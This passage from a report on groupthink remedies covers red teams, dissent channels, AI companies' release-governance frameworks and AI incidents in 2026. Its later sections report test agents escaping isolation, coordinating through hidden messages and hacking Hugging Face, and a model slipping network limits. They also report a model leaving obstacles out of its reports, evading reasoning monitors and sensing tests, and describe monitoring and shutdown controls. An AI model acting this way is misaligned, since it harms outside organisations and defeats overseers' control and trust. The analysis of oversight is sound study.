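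Agencies can score secret forecasts internally. Mandel and his colleague Alan Barnes did this with real forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. They found that the analysts were too cautious, and that making their probabilities more extreme would have corrected much of the error. The rarity of some events is a bigger obstacle than secrecy, but many large questions can be broken into smaller ones that will have answers. Officials can't practise forecasting nuclear war, but they can make dozens of forecasts about whether tests will finish on time or parts will fail, and their scores would give some idea of whose judgement to trust.

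### Two secret raids

A *red team* attacks a plan or assessment from the point of view of an opponent or critic. No published experiment seems to have tested whether red teams improve major government decisions. They can find weaknesses, but the people who commission them don't always want to know. In Millennium Challenge, a large American military exercise in 2002, a retired Marine general, Paul Van Riper, commanded the enemy side and sank much of the American fleet in a simulated surprise attack. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what he could do, and he gave up his command in protest.

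When an operation is secret, each reviewer is also another person who might leak the plan. On 24 April 1980, eight helicopters set out to rescue the hostages in Iran. The plan required six at a landing site in the desert, but mechanical faults and dust left only five, so the mission was called off before it got near Tehran. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit a transport plane and eight men died.

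A review group under Admiral James Holloway found that the planners had shared the plan with so few people that no qualified outsider had tested it. The Joint Chiefs had reviewed it, but this was in effect a review of their own work. Weather specialists knew that clouds of fine dust could form over that desert, but the security rules kept them from talking to the pilots, who were taken by surprise. The group also thought that planners without such tight constraints would probably have asked for at least ten helicopters.

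An outsider with security clearance could have done the arithmetic. If each helicopter independently had a 20% chance of dropping out, the chance of having at least six left would be about 80% with eight helicopters and 97% with ten. Dust could stop several at once, so the true benefit of two more was probably smaller, but adding them was an easy precaution. The plan was poorly tested, but this doesn't show that the rescue would have worked with more helicopters, because the most dangerous part, in Tehran, was still to come.

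In 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and very few officials knew about it. According to published accounts, the lead analyst was 95% sure he was there, several officials put the probability at about 80%, and the CIA's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. Shortly before the decision, a red team drawn mainly from the National Counterterrorism Center reviewed the evidence, and its lowest estimate was 40%. Morell told President Obama that people's estimates differed because of their experience, not because they had different information. Morell remembered the CIA's mistake about Iraq's weapons. Obama said the odds were about even and ordered the raid.

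Obama was right that estimates ranging from 40 to 95% didn't justify much confidence, but they aren't equivalent to a 50% chance. If the advisers have all seen the same evidence, as Morell said they had, a sensible starting point is the average, which is 69% for the four figures above. If they have seen different evidence, the decision-maker should get them to share it and estimate again. Either way, she should ask the advisers with the highest and lowest estimates to explain their reasoning, in case one of them has noticed something the others missed.

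She should also work out how sure she needs to be, as with the rocket flight. Let *B* be the benefit of a raid if bin Laden is there and *C* the cost if he isn't. The raid is worth it when

$$pB > (1 - p)C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{B + C}.$$

If the benefit of finding bin Laden is twice the harm of a failed raid, she needs only a 33% probability that he is there. All four estimates are above that, so she can go ahead without settling the disagreement. If the harm is one and a half times the benefit, she needs 60%. The average is still above that, but the red team's lowest estimate is below it, so she should find out more if she can do so without bin Laden being warned or moving. A wide range of estimates is a reason to look for more evidence only when it includes the figure at which she would change her mind.

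Bin Laden was there, but that is only weak evidence that the lead analyst had judged the intelligence better than the red team's sceptic. The outcome was only about 2.4 times as likely under the analyst's estimate of 95% as under the sceptic's 40%. The red team doesn't seem to have changed the decision, but it was useful because it meant Obama knew about the doubts when he took the risk.

Better preparation for the raid itself may have mattered more. The troops rehearsed on a full-size model of the compound. Obama asked for a larger force that could fight its way out, and commanders added helicopters. One of the two helicopters carrying the assault team crashed in the compound, and a spare helped take everybody home. The United States had also built up permanent special operations commands after 1980, so it didn't have to assemble a force from units that hardly knew each other.

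### Formal dissent channels

A dissent channel lets officials send an objection past their immediate superiors. The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, after many diplomats protested against the invasion of Cambodia. An employee can write to the Secretary of State's policy planning staff, which distributes the message to senior officials and must ensure the writer gets a serious reply, normally within two months. The department's rules forbid retaliation, and the messages are supposed to stay inside the department.

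Diplomats used the State Department's dissent channel only 123 times in its first four decades, or about three times a year. The rules can't fully protect dissenters' careers, because a superior can always find another reason not to promote them. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, and his staff sent a telegram objecting to American silence about mass killings by the Pakistani army. President Nixon didn't change his policy, and Blood soon lost his post. In 2017 about a thousand diplomats signed a dissent against President Trump's ban on travellers from several mainly Muslim countries. Trump's spokesman said they should accept the administration's programme or leave.

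The State Department's dissent channel can deliver a warning quickly. On 13 July 2021, about two dozen staff at the embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government might collapse soon after American troops left. Secretary of State Antony Blinken read the message and replied. Kabul fell on 15 August, and the evacuation was chaotic. It is hard to tell what the message changed, because the government was already planning to fly out Afghans who had worked for the Americans and had only about a month to act on the warning.

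The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, has a channel better suited to technical disputes. An employee who disagrees with a safety decision can submit a *differing professional opinion*. A panel that wasn't involved in the decision examines the objection, with one member chosen from names the employee suggests. A manager then decides, and the employee can appeal. This goes further than recording dissent, because the panel has to examine whether the objection is correct.

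People who work on secret programmes have fewer options. A 1998 law lets intelligence employees take an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside an agency. The law didn't originally forbid agencies to retaliate, but a presidential directive in 2012 and another law in 2014 added that protection. These rules are mainly meant for reporting wrongdoing, so an engineer who thinks a lawful decision is too risky may have nothing that counts as an urgent concern.

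Nobody seems to have measured whether dissent channels lead to better decisions. Counting messages doesn't help much, because a low number may mean that people are satisfied, are afraid, or can persuade their superiors without a formal protest. A better measure would be how often the dissenters turned out to be right and how often their messages changed something. The State Department could work this out from its own files.

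### The evidence for each remedy

| Remedy | How it should help | Quality of evidence | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned devil's advocate | Raises objections that nobody else would | Many experiments, mostly with students; better than no criticism | People treat it as a performance |
| Sincere dissenter | Makes others think about both sides | Several experiments, but few measure correct decisions | The group excludes or labels the dissenter |
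| Multiple advocacy | Gives each serious option an equal defender | Historical cases | Unequal access to secrets, or a custodian who takes sides |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Stops analysts settling on the first explanation that fits | A few small experiments; little or no benefit | Ignores supporting evidence and prior probabilities |
| Accountability | Makes people check their reasoning in advance | Many experiments; helps under narrow conditions | People tell a known audience what it wants to hear |
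| Combined separate estimates | Cancels individual errors | Large tournaments over four years; the strongest evidence here | Rare events, and advisers who share the same mistake |
| Red team inside a compartment | Gives a secret plan or assessment an independent check | Individual cases | It arrives too late, or the sponsor ignores it |
| Formal dissent channel | Carries an objection past immediate superiors | Individual cases and counts of messages | Nobody has to act on it, and careers suffer |

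## Who decides whether an AI company releases a model?

AI companies have written versions of several of these remedies into their *safety frameworks*, which are published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. These frameworks mainly cover *frontier models*, those at or near the highest general capability of their time. Companies normally decide for themselves whether to release a model, so these rules are often the only formal check on the decision.

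OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, adopted its first framework in December 2023 and set up a Safety Advisory Group to review dangerous capabilities (OpenAI, 2023). The latest published version, the *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), is dated 15 April 2025 and covers three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It is meant to prevent only "severe harm", which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

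### From test results to a release

When OpenAI wants to release a new model, staff first run automated tests and put the results in a *Capabilities Report*. OpenAI has already set the scores that suggest a model may have reached one of two thresholds, *High* or *Critical*. In cybersecurity, a model at the High threshold could, for example, automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. At the Critical threshold, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for deeper tests, such as attacks by human experts.

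If the model has reached High, staff write a *Safeguards Report*. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stricter conditions.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations about a release, but the CEO, or someone the CEO chooses, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The CEO can also decide without the group, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the group no power to "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the final decision within the group. The group is supposed to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

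Members of the Safety Advisory Group know that the CEO will read their advice and can decline to reappoint them. Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that if they also know what the CEO wants, they will tend to agree.

The CEO answers to the board. Under the April 2025 text, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But a right to reverse a release is much less useful than a right to block one, because withdrawing a model from OpenAI's own service doesn't undo an attack that somebody has already carried out with it.

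OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report suspected violations. The company may withhold highly sensitive information, and it limits access to its models and data to people who need it for their work. As a result, an engineer who works on a different part of the model might not learn enough to object.

### What has changed since April 2025

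OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year and expected to update it before any model reached Critical. It hadn't published a new version by 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that a model called Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity.

The April 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but doesn't specify any itself. Two weeks before the announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described stricter isolation and monitoring for work on Astra, and OpenAI could argue that this counts as specifying a standard. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by two advocacy groups that criticise OpenAI's governance, says the company improvised the safeguards when it needed them. The critics have the better argument,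 because the point of setting a standard in advance is to do it before anyone knows which model it will delay, and OpenAI wrote this one when Astra was already in training.

One of the August changes gave staff more authority. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, as the US Navy does with its submarines. But the rule applies to what models do during training and testing, and doesn't affect who approves a release.

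OpenAI has since extended its reviews to earlier stages. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in late September, proposes that the company be required to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. Ideally, the documentation would be a *safety case*, a structured argument about the risk, backed by evidence. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal deployment (use in the company's own work) and another before release to outsiders.

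In its November post, OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the April 2025 text makes the group responsible for reviewing every deployment the framework covers. This may just be loose wording, but if it isn't, the group is no longer guaranteed a role in these reviews.

OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company still used the old ratings in November. The April 2025 text therefore seems to remain in force, with newer practices added.

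In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, meant to satisfy California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It refers readers to the older framework for who decides on deployment, and adds that the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees risk for EU purposes.

Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version, partly because it mostly covers models that OpenAI has released to outsiders and omits the promise to halt development at Critical. California can penalize OpenAI for breaking the newer document, so the weaker promises are the ones with legal force. The newer document is stricter in one respect, because it counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage as severe.

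OpenAI must present any material change to the *Frontier Governance Framework* to the Safety and Security Committee and publish its reasons within 30 days. The *Preparedness Framework* contains OpenAI's most ambitious promises, but they are easier to withdraw because the CEO can change that document after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group.

### A duty to ignore profit

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later raised money through a company it controlled. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let it turn that company into a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General's Office said it had secured concessions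 to ensure that safety would come first.

Under the most unusual concession, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

Whether a director counts shareholders' lost profits can change a decision even when everyone agrees on the risk. Suppose a release would do harm worth 1,000 if it went wrong, and that if it were delayed, the public would lose 10 in benefits and shareholders would lose 40 in profits. A director who counts both losses should accept a risk of up to 5% (50/1,000), while one who counts only the public's loss should accept no more than 1% (10/1,000). If the risk is 2%, the first director releases the model and the second waits.

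The duty is easy to get around, though. A director can argue, perhaps sincerely, that profits pay for safety research or keep a careful company ahead of careless ones. The shareholders' 40 then counts as a loss to the mission, and the limit goes back up to 5%. Not For Private Gain also points out that OpenAI hasn't said which decisions it treats as matters of safety and security.

The agreements also strengthened the Safety and Security Committee. It is now a committee of the Foundation's board and can require safeguards, including a halt to a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, isn't a director of the company but can observe its board meetings.

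| Who | Power in the April 2025 text | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Advises on every covered deployment | OpenAI now writes that it "may" review decisions |
| CEO or delegate | Decides, with or without the group's advice | None announced |
| Safety and Security Committee | Reviews decisions and demands reports | Can block a release or require safeguards |
| Board of directors | Can reverse a decision | The company's directors must ignore profit when deciding on safety |

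Kolter testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman. According to Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had twice formally asked for model delays and met no resistance, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. This is good evidence that the committee uses its power. But he didn't give reasons for the delays, so outsiders can't judge whether they made anyone safer. The contract that gives the committee its approval right is also still secret.

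People disagree about whether the directors are meeting their duty. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant", mainly because its models escaped from a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it.

That is evidence of poor judgement by staff. It is much weaker evidence about the directors, who may never have heard of the problem. The critics acknowledge that they don't know whether the committee was involved. To prove a breach, someone would have to show that directors faced a safety decision and took profit into account. The company holds the records that could settle this.

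California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so a court could rule against OpenAI without deciding whether the directors fulfilled their duty.

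The two boards also have nearly the same members. The critical *OpenAI Report Card* counts 11 people on the Foundation's board, all but two of whom are also directors of the company. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The other nine are responsible for overseeing their own decisions as company directors. They must also switch between two standards, because they can't consider profit in safety and security decisions but can in others.

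### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that applied in 2025 required the CEO and a Responsible Scaling Officer to decide jointly whether a Claude model's safeguards were good enough for release. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can choose some of the directors. The officer's approval is a useful check only if the officer is willing to refuse the CEO, but OpenAI's rules don't require a second person's approval.

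Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy seems to have changed what the company promises more than who decides on releases. Anthropic now publishes regular *Risk Reports* on the dangers of its models and a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* of the safeguards it plans to build. It also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

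Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the world could become less safe. This is a serious argument, but if every company reasons this way, none will stop. The argument also makes the decision depend on how far ahead the company is, and companies know little about the models their rivals haven't released. American officials had the same difficulty with Soviet missiles in 1958 and greatly overestimated Soviet strength.

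OpenAI has a narrower exception. It may lower its own requirements if a rival develops or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, which will be hard if the rival hasn't released the model. It must also publicly admit the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

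Google DeepMind gives the decision to a committee. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company can release a model that reaches a "critical capability level" only after an internal governance body finds the model's safety case adequate. The February 2025 version named three councils that might make this judgment, including one for the safety of artificial general intelligence. Formally, such a council has the authority to decide, which OpenAI's advisory group lacks. But Google chose the councils' members from its own staff, and the framework gives little indication of how they vote or which executives could overrule them.

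### Scoring the rules

Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, compared 12 companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. The governance criteria include a management risk committee that meets regularly, a procedure for go/no-go decisions, and a board committee responsible for risk.

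The companies' overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company could raise its score to 52% by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. Almost none had stated in numbers how much risk they would accept or specified the capabilities at which they would stop development.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a company is careless, because some of the criteria may be beyond what anyone can yet do. OpenAI, for instance, argues that safety cases for AI models are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings unfamiliar behaviour. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's changes of 2026.

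The researchers graded only documents, so a framework earns credit for an advisory group and a board committee even if the CEO ignores the group and the committee never meets. OpenAI had publicly stressed the importance of monitoring its models' reasoning, but Not For Private Gain quotes the company's admission that these monitors weren't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Someone grading only the published promises would have missed that. The scores are still useful for finding missing rules, which matter because it is hard to hold a company to a limit it never set.

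### What OpenAI's board didn't know in 2023

A board can have all the powers it needs but lack the information to use them. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Four of its six members made the decision: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four members who had dismissed him lost their seats.

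Toner gave her reasons in an interview on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman hadn't told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so they couldn't tell how well those processes worked. The complaint about ChatGPT is less serious than it sounds, because developers could already use similar models, and hardly anyone at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to become so popular.

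The journalist Keach Hagey describes more worrying examples in *The Optimist* (2025). By her account, Altman told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three new GPT-4 features. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. Nobody mentioned this during an hours-long board meeting, and a director found out from an employee afterwards.

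The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down, but that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. According to the summary OpenAI published, the old board hadn't acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also criticised the directors for acting without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer.

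This seems to contradict Toner, but both accounts could be true. The directors may not have thought any particular product was dangerous. They may have concluded that they couldn't find out if one was, because they depended on Altman for the facts. OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders can't check how the investigators dealt with that possibility.

Sutskever's sworn testimony in October 2025, also in Musk's lawsuit, made the directors' methods look worse. He had written them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He hadn't checked some of the claims with the people they concerned. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and didn't show it to Altman. He thought the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced, and said he had since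 learned to treat second-hand information as a reason to investigate further.

The directors suspected that Altman was hiding things from them, and responded by keeping their case against him secret from everyone else. This may have been necessary to act at all, since Altman could have organised his supporters if he had known. But when they announced the dismissal, they gave employees almost no evidence for it. The board had the formal authority to choose the CEO, but staff and investors had little reason to trust the board and could make its choice unworkable.

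The Safety and Security Committee has clearer powers over releases than those the board used in 2023, but it may be no better informed. Its members are part-time directors. The company must give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee's members have their own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a grantmaking organisation. Even two or three independent staff with access to test results could routinely check what executives tell the committee against the paperwork, as Toner did with GPT-4.

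## How did AI companies' procedures hold up in 2026?

A review before release can't catch problems in a model that nobody plans to release. OpenAI's worst failure of 2026 came mainly from such a model, which broke into another company during testing. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused training or held models back several times that year. Only one of those decisions clearly followed from a threshold in a written framework. The companies made the others after an incident or because someone at the company thought it wise.

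### Caution that the rules didn't require

In April, Anthropic gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations instead of releasing it to the public. The model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy hadn't required this, so the company was using its own judgement. Most outsiders couldn't use the model and had to take Anthropic's word about how dangerous it was. A company can benefit if people think its model is too powerful to sell, but creating that impression by withholding the model means losing sales.

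In July, OpenAI described taking an internal model offline after the model got around its restrictions to finish tasks. Staff lost a tool they liked while the company built new safeguards. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the decision and the candid account of it, but thought OpenAI had learned too little. He argued that catching each attempt won't work for long if models keep trying to escape and getting better at it. NASA similarly learned too little from the faults on Starliner's early flights.

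### Who knew what before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI tests how well its models can break into computer systems so it knows which safeguards the models need. During one test, *agents* (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their isolated machines and attacked Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
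|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Agents left messages for each other on an internal server, then used it to reach the internet | An internal team saw some of this in late May |
| 4 and 5 July | The agents overloaded the server and it failed | The security team opened an incident, but the leaders in charge didn't know about the messages |
| 8 July | OpenAI finished rebuilding the server, and agents got back onto the internet and started a new message board | Staff didn't yet understand that agents had been cooperating |
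| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which announced an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | Agents gained control of a group of OpenAI's own research machines | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face | OpenAI, which notified Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its involvement | The public |

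Somebody at OpenAI therefore knew about the messages and the internet access about six weeks before the break-in, but the leaders who handled the server failure did not. They closed the hole they had found, rebuilt the server and let the tests resume. Rebuilding the server wiped the agents' messages, which would probably have been the clearest sign of what was going on.

The separation between the two groups looks more like Vaughan's structural secrecy than the result of a secrecy rule, since OpenAI's account doesn't mention one. Staff also misjudged some of what they did see. For example, they linked suspicious activity to the test but saw no need to stop it, which was a mistake about the facts rather than a dispute over how much danger to accept.

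The warning was probably harder to recognise in May than it is now. Shepparton News cites a Reuters report that OpenAI often ran several tests at once, producing more data than its employees could easily keep up with. The sighting may have been one odd report among many. But OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals should have led to a faster response.

OpenAI's automated monitors, which read a model's *chain of thought* (the reasoning it writes down while working), covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI said in August that it had considered training and internal use the riskiest work because they gave capable models access to tools and sensitive systems. It's hard to see why these tests ranked lower, since they also gave capable models tools, and OpenAI had told the models to attack software with fewer safeguards in place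 than its public products have.

### Telling the people affected

OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of understanding what had happened there. It was much slower to disclose that its agents had also taken over a German-language wiki for programmers. Outside researchers documented more than 15,000 edits, with activity going back to mid-May. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, Reuters found that OpenAI had known for weeks and kept quiet while it dealt with criticism over Hugging Face.

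OpenAI replied that it had already published similar examples of misbehaviour, and that AI companies had no clear standard for reporting such incidents. The first point is a fair answer to researchers studying how the models behave, but people who run a website need to know what happened to their own site.

Australian officials waited longer for a report. In June an AI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and they received a report of it only in September. A company that doesn't notice such an incident needs better monitoring, while one that notices and doesn't tell anyone needs a deadline for telling the people affected. At Hugging Face, nearly all the delay was in noticing. In the wiki case, OpenAI knew for weeks before the public did. Either way, the affected organisation loses time it could have used to close the gap and check whether anyone's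 records were exposed.

### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the break-in. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, but the *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, first repeated the newspaper's account without asking OpenAI for comment, then added the denial.

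Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate subjects, such as biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The two sides disagree partly about whether to call this arrangement a team.

It matters more whether anyone still considers all the risks together. Constantin writes that no single team does. Jain could, but she also has to run the rest of the safety organisation. Some problems cross subjects, as in the Hugging Face attack, where a cybersecurity test exposed habits that agents had probably picked up in training. But specialists who sit with the people building the models may hear about problems sooner. Outsiders would need to compare the company's risk assessments before and after the change to know which effect was larger.

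### The pauses of August

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on the model wherever it didn't yet meet stricter security rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said its Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. This is the year's clearest example of a company restricting its own work because of a written threshold. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration.

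On 18 August OpenAI announced a broader measure. For two weeks it had stopped *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra as its reasons. If the two weeks were over by the announcement, the pause would have begun by 4 August, three days before OpenAI said that Astra might be Critical, which suggests that the attack was the main trigger.

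eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that Sam Altman told *TIME* that OpenAI paused because its best models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" while improving faster than the company expected, not because of a single incident. If so, OpenAI paused partly because it judged that the written rules were no longer enough. Its announcement said it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework.

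The company also revised its safety requirements. Monitors must now watch all reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, uses tools. For Astra, they must watch all tool use. Staff must also produce stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. New incident rules, which were not in place at the time of the late-May sighting, specify when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

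OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors. After a few years without an incident, somebody will probably suggest saving that money, as happened at NASA after Challenger.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a 186-page risk report in which Anthropic said a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. But OpenAI had also tested and approved its isolated machines before the agents got out of them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that every major AI lab had recently reported cyber incidents. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted outside cyber tests, so the two companies differed less in their actions than in their statements about pausing.

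OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August. Four days later, it published a test based on the Hugging Face attack. The test gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

That is a big improvement, but a model that never cheats in a test may still cheat occasionally in use. If OpenAI ran 100 tests, a model that cheats one time in 50 would have a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of passing them all. If OpenAI then ran 1,000 agents on similar tasks, about 20 would try to break out. The test also closely copied the previous failure, and the next failure began with a task unrelated to hacking.

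### The second escape

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post. It was supposed to use only stored copies of web pages. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot.

Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown system then failed, and the model kept going for another two and a half hours. If this was a top-priority alert, staff missed the 30-minute deadline in the August rules by about two hours.

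OpenAI's written safety case for the run assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, but monitoring detected it. Because the safety case stated both assumptions, the company could see at once which one had failed. India.com's *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* quotes the company's decision to pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and attacked the system again itself. OpenAI also abandoned training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised what it did.

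OpenAI's response to escaped agents had improved by September, although the security upgrades it made after Hugging Face proved insufficient, as Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. In the spring, more than seven weeks passed between the first sighting of agents on the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. In September, the whole episode lasted less than three hours. The September breach was also much less serious, so the new procedures do not account for the whole difference in harm.

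Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, a system OpenAI has introduced since then. Before a model in OpenAI's research systems produces any output, the software running it must get permission from Control Room. Staff or an automated monitor can withdraw that permission, and the model stops within 35 seconds. Any task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case. If Control Room breaks down, the most advanced research models can't run, and OpenAI planned to extend this to the rest. A failure like the one in September, when the shutdown system failed and the model continued, should now stop the model.

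### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authority or at telling users what work it had done. These are problems with the model's behaviour, but the Preparedness Framework's thresholds are based on what a model can do, so OpenAI was using its judgement, or perhaps applying the August demand for stronger evidence of good behaviour.

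OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to its safety document, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring.

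It's unclear what the two-month delay achieved. OpenAI objected partly to how GPT-6.1 reported its work, but GPT-6.2 did worse in one aspect of this than GPT-6, the model already on sale. GPT-6.1 may have been worse still, in which case the delay helped. Or OpenAI may have decided that the remaining fault was acceptable. Outsiders can't tell, because the published comparisons are with GPT-6. OpenAI could settle this by publishing GPT-6.1's results on the same tests.

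The company also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first public release to reach the High threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It released the model with extra monitoring, as its framework allows.

### Three dismissals

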